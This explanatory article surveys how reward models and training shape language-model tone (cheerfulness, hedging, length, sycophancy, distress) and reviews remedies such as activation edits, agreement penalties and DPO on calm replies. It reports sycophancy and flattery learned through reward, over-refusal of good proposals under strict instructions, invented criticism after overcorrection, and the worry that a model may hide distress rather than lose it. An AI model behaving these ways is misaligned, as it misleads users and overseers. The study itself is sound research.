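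Whether a cheerful tone is an alignment failure depends partly on whether the model drops it when asked. OpenAI pointed out that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, no single default could suit them all. If a user can turn the cheerfulness off with one sentence, it is a default that some people will like and others will change. If the model stays cheerful after being asked to stop, it is failing to follow a reasonable instruction, even if the cheerfulness does no other harm.

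Passing the third test can't make up for failing either of the others. Users who don't know that a model's forecasts are too high have no reason to ask for different ones, and asking for plain language might remove the exclamation marks without changing the forecasts. That would be worse for users in one respect, because the enthusiasm was at least a hint to be careful.

The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm fail the first test, but a cheerful answer about a grant passes it if the odds given are correct. Whether that answer also passes the second test is unknown, because neither Cheng and colleagues nor Rathi and colleagues compared cheerful and flat versions of the same facts.

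## What happens when developers try to remove a style?

When a developer tries to train away a style it considers harmful, the attempt also provides evidence about where the style came from. If a model writes fewer lists after its developer removes a preference for lists from the reward model, that preference was at least part of the cause. But a developer can also suppress a habit by training hard in the opposite direction, so success doesn't always reveal the cause. For example, training on calm answers might calm a model even if its agitation came from pretraining.

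Of the four remedies below, only the last has a test on emotional tone.

| Remedy | What it changes | What researchers tested it on | Effect on a language model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra counterfactual pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | The reward model's training data | Length, structure, jargon, sycophancy, vagueness | Unknown |
| Removing a bias direction (Fein and colleagues) | The reward model's activations | Length, hedging, stated confidence, answer order, agreement | Known for length only, with best-of-n sampling |
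| Agreement penalty (Shapira and colleagues) | The reward | Nothing yet | Unknown |
| DPO on calm answers (Soligo and colleagues) | The language model | Expressions of distress | Known |

### Adding counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models that favoured features such as jargon more than people did. They searched the training data for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, and the researchers paired this new version with the original preferred answer, which remained the preferred one. They mixed these pairs with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena and fine-tuned the reward models on the combined data.

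The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did in the first place. (The rise for sycophancy may mean little, since the human judges of those pairs hardly agreed with one another.)

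The design of the pairs makes overcorrection likely. In every new pair, the answer with the added feature loses, so the reward model learns to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. This does little harm when the feature is vagueness, which is nearly always a fault. But people often like lists, so a reward model that penalizes them will match people's preferences less well. Using the same method against cheerfulness, by making every gushing rewrite lose, could produce a reward model that gives cold answers higher scores. It would be safer to have people choose between the cheerful and the plain version for each prompt, and to train on their choices.

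The experiment shows that new data can override a reward model's bias toward jargon and vagueness, but not that the old data caused the bias. The researchers did not go on to train a language model, so the effect on actual answers is unknown.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues left the training data alone and edited the reward model's activations. To find the direction that represents hedging, they took the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", averaged the activations of each set, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result to length 1 and called it p. They then changed the activation h of every new answer, just before the reward model turns it into a score:

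h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The term p · h measures how far the answer lies along the hedging direction. Suppose p · h is 3 for a hedged answer and 0 for a direct one, and the reward model's last layer multiplies it by −0.5. Hedging then lowers the answer's score by 1.5 points. With α = 1, the edit removes the whole component, and this penalty disappears.

After the edit, the reward models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, but they now scored hedged answers higher on questions where they could not. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1% after the hedging edit. Removing the directions for length, hedging and answer order together lowered it to 69.3%.

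Another experiment on stated confidence illustrates that removing too much of a style does damage. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and checked whether the reward models preferred higher confidence on questions they got right. The table gives the correlation (higher is better).

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
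| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The full edit doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other, probably because that model's preference for confidence contained useful information about whether the answer was right. At α = 1.5, which reverses the component at half strength instead of removing it, the correlation disappeared for both models.

The method failed on sycophancy. When Fein and colleagues tried to make the reward models agree less with users who were wrong, the models also agreed less with users who were right, or the change caused some other harm. The reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so one edit affects both.

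Nobody has tried this on cheerfulness. Reward models score positive words differently depending on the question, so deleting a general "positive" direction could make them worse at scoring how well a word fits. If they also mix warmth with agreement, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to, warmth may be as hard to remove cleanly as sycophancy was.

### Length, the most mature case

Developers have more experience correcting length than any other stylistic bias. They can balance the preference data, curate it, or subtract a length term from the reward during training. Balancing gives the best evidence about what causes long answers, because it removes the suspected cause without also pushing the model toward short ones. In at least one setting, it shortened a trained model's answers.

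Data curation has led several recent reward models to penalise long answers instead of favouring them. The edit by Fein and colleagues works on both kinds of model. It cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in an older model that favoured long answers, and raised it slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, in a newer model that penalised them.

They also point out that many corrections aim to remove the link between length and reward measured across all prompts together. Preference training compares answers to the same prompt, where a bias can persist even when the overall link is close to zero. When they chose the best of 64 answers to each chat prompt, their edit reduced the average strength of the link within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For the chat prompts, they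 had to find a new length direction instead of reusing the one from mathematics, which suggests that a correction for tone might also need separate versions for different kinds of writing, such as condolences and code reviews.

### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing

Shapira and colleagues asked a narrower question: how little can a developer change the reward and still stop training from making a model more sycophantic? Their answer applies to prompts in which the user is mistaken. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the mistake and 0 if it corrects it. The developer replaces the reward r with

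r(x, y) − λ(x) × A(x, y), where λ(x) = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights exp(r/β) of agreeing and correcting answers. Without a penalty, training would multiply the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. The penalty λ is the number of reward points that exactly cancels this factor. If training would make agreement rarer anyway, λ is zero.

The formula works for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. For the upbeat openings, m₁ was 20.1, m₀ was 1 and β was 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1 × log 20.1, or about 0.3. This equals the reward gap and keeps the share of upbeat openings at 20%, when it would otherwise rise to 83%. The penalty can be smaller than the average reward gap. In the example where one flat answer in 100 is superb, upbeat answers lead by 0.27 points on average, but the penalty at β = 1 is only 0.13 because the superb flat answers already limit the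 rise in upbeat answers. At β = 0.1 they prevent that rise entirely, so the penalty is zero.

Every agreeing answer loses the same number of points, so training still favours the better answers among those that agree with the user and among those that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models no more agreeable than the starting one, the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But the method only prevents training from making the model more agreeable, so if the starting model endorses 40% of users' mistakes, the corrected one will too.

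The penalty also requires a way to recognise that the user is mistaken and a way to detect agreement, both of which are hard to get. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer emphasises whatever supports the user's view, and training may produce forms of it that the detector misses. Calculating λ for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all of them. The average rate can then hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a reward gap of 0.5 and the other half a gap of 0.1, with a starting rate of 20% and β = 0.1. A penalty of about 0.41 keeps the average at 20%, but the rate becomes 39% on the first half and 1% on the second.

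Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. A test would also help show what causes sycophancy. If agreement grew despite an accurate penalty, the cause would have to be something other than the reward for agreement on those prompts, such as habits that spread from other prompts. To apply such a penalty to tone, a developer would also have to decide on which prompts cheerfulness counts as a mistake.

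### Calming Gemma

One remedy has been tested directly on tone. Soligo and colleagues used it on Gemma 27B, whose replies became distressed when users kept rejecting its answers. To get calm examples, they added reassurance to the prompts, such as telling the model that it was "naturally calm and centered". This lowered the average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more out of 10. So the researchers kept only conversations that scored 0 or 1 throughout, deleted the reassurance from the prompts, and paired 280 of the calm replies with frustrated replies to the same questions.

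One pass of DPO over these pairs reduced the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, but the improvement extended to factual questions, ordinary user requests and longer conversations. Scores on mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not fall. Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies did not reduce the distress. The contrast between preferred and rejected answers seems to matter a lot, both here and in the sycophancy that OLMo developed through DPO.

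The repair is better at preventing distress than at stopping it once it has started. When the researchers had the repaired model continue text from an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more, about the same as for the base model.

Soligo and colleagues also worried that the model might have learned to hide its distress. They found that training only the later layers did not work, while training a few middle layers worked nearly as well as training all of them. Signs of negative emotion in the middle layers also became weaker, even when the model was reading highly frustrated text. Both results suggest that the training changed the model's internal processing as well as its wording, but the researchers warn that a more capable model might learn to suppress only the expression of distress.

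The experiment doesn't show what caused Gemma's distress, but it does show that 280 preference pairs on one kind of puzzle were enough to change the model's tone across many kinds of conversation. An unintended bias toward one tone in a much larger dataset could plausibly do the same, although ordinary pairs would favor that tone far less consistently.

The calm replies may also have made the repaired model more upbeat, since some of the deleted reassurance told the model to "stay positive". The published scores would not show this, because the frustration scale doesn't penalise cheerfulness.

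### What developers say they want

OpenAI has dropped most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the version announced in February 2025, in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the default was a warm, empathetic and helpful manner. OpenAI reorganised the current version, dated 29 October 2026, around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes following social and professional norms.

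The models can have just as strong a style with fewer rules about it, because they still have to write in some tone. Training will now set that tone through broader values and raters' interpretations of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The new version is more a statement of aims than a description of current models. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays a Reuters report.

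At Anthropic, Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of the constitution that sets out the company's aims for Claude, which include being honest and helpful. Under the constitution, Claude should be tactful without being dishonest. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Askell says that Claude can tell people something that is hard to hear, but that it shouldn't be "harsh and mean". Asking for tact is also a choice of style, and not a neutral one.

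OpenAI's releases give a better idea of how often a developer changes its mind about tone. Most of the changes in the table come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The June change comes from Mirchandani's *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (2026), and the October one from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies OpenAI's notes.

| 2026 | Model | Announced change in style |
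|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats, less overly declarative phrasing |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |
| June | GPT-5.5 Instant | More conversational |
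| 29 October | GPT-6 | More concise, less flattering |

Each change replaces one style with another, and the new style can have its own side effects. For example, cutting caveats makes answers easier to read but could also make them sound more certain than they should. These updates are poor tests of what causes a style, because the notes include no measurements of tone and mostly do not explain how OpenAI made the change. The January update changed only the system prompt. The October update applied to people who were on the free and cheapest plans or not signed in, and the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change.

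### Overcorrection

OpenAI has admitted to overcorrecting at least once. It had instructed an earlier model to use people's names less often, and some users complained that ChatGPT no longer used their names unless they asked. The company began rolling out a fix in December 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*).

Overcorrecting flattery would be more serious. Suppose a developer penalises praise by 0.3 points at β = 0.1, using a detector that doesn't distinguish deserved praise from flattery. Before the penalty, the model praises 90% of good essays and 50% of weak ones. The penalty divides the odds of praise by about 20 for both, so the model then praises 31% of good essays and 5% of weak ones. A student with a good essay will usually get no praise, and may be told about invented faults if the model has learned that criticism avoids the penalty.

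Real models show signs of this trade-off. Turning down the "loving" signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it less sycophantic but harsher. In SoundnessBench, strict instructions made models reject most of the good proposals along with the bad. Even if a cold model stays accurate, as Ibrahim and colleagues' terse models did, people may stop reading its answers. Developers should therefore test a correction on work that deserves praise as well as work that doesn't.

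### Users who want different tones

Users want different styles, so even a perfectly measured correction would leave some of them unhappy. OpenAI has responded by letting ChatGPT users choose a base style and adjust traits such as warmth and the use of emojis. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, counts five such settings, available since December 2025, and says that most people have never opened them. If so, the default still determines the tone for most users. The new Model Spec also covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out people's preferences. That could suit the tone to each user without any effort from them, but a model that learns what someone enjoys hearing may also learn to flatter them.

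Settings are a reasonable way to handle disagreements about tone, as long as they change nothing else. Simply instructing a model to be warm can lower its accuracy, so a developer should check whether a warmth setting does this before offering it.
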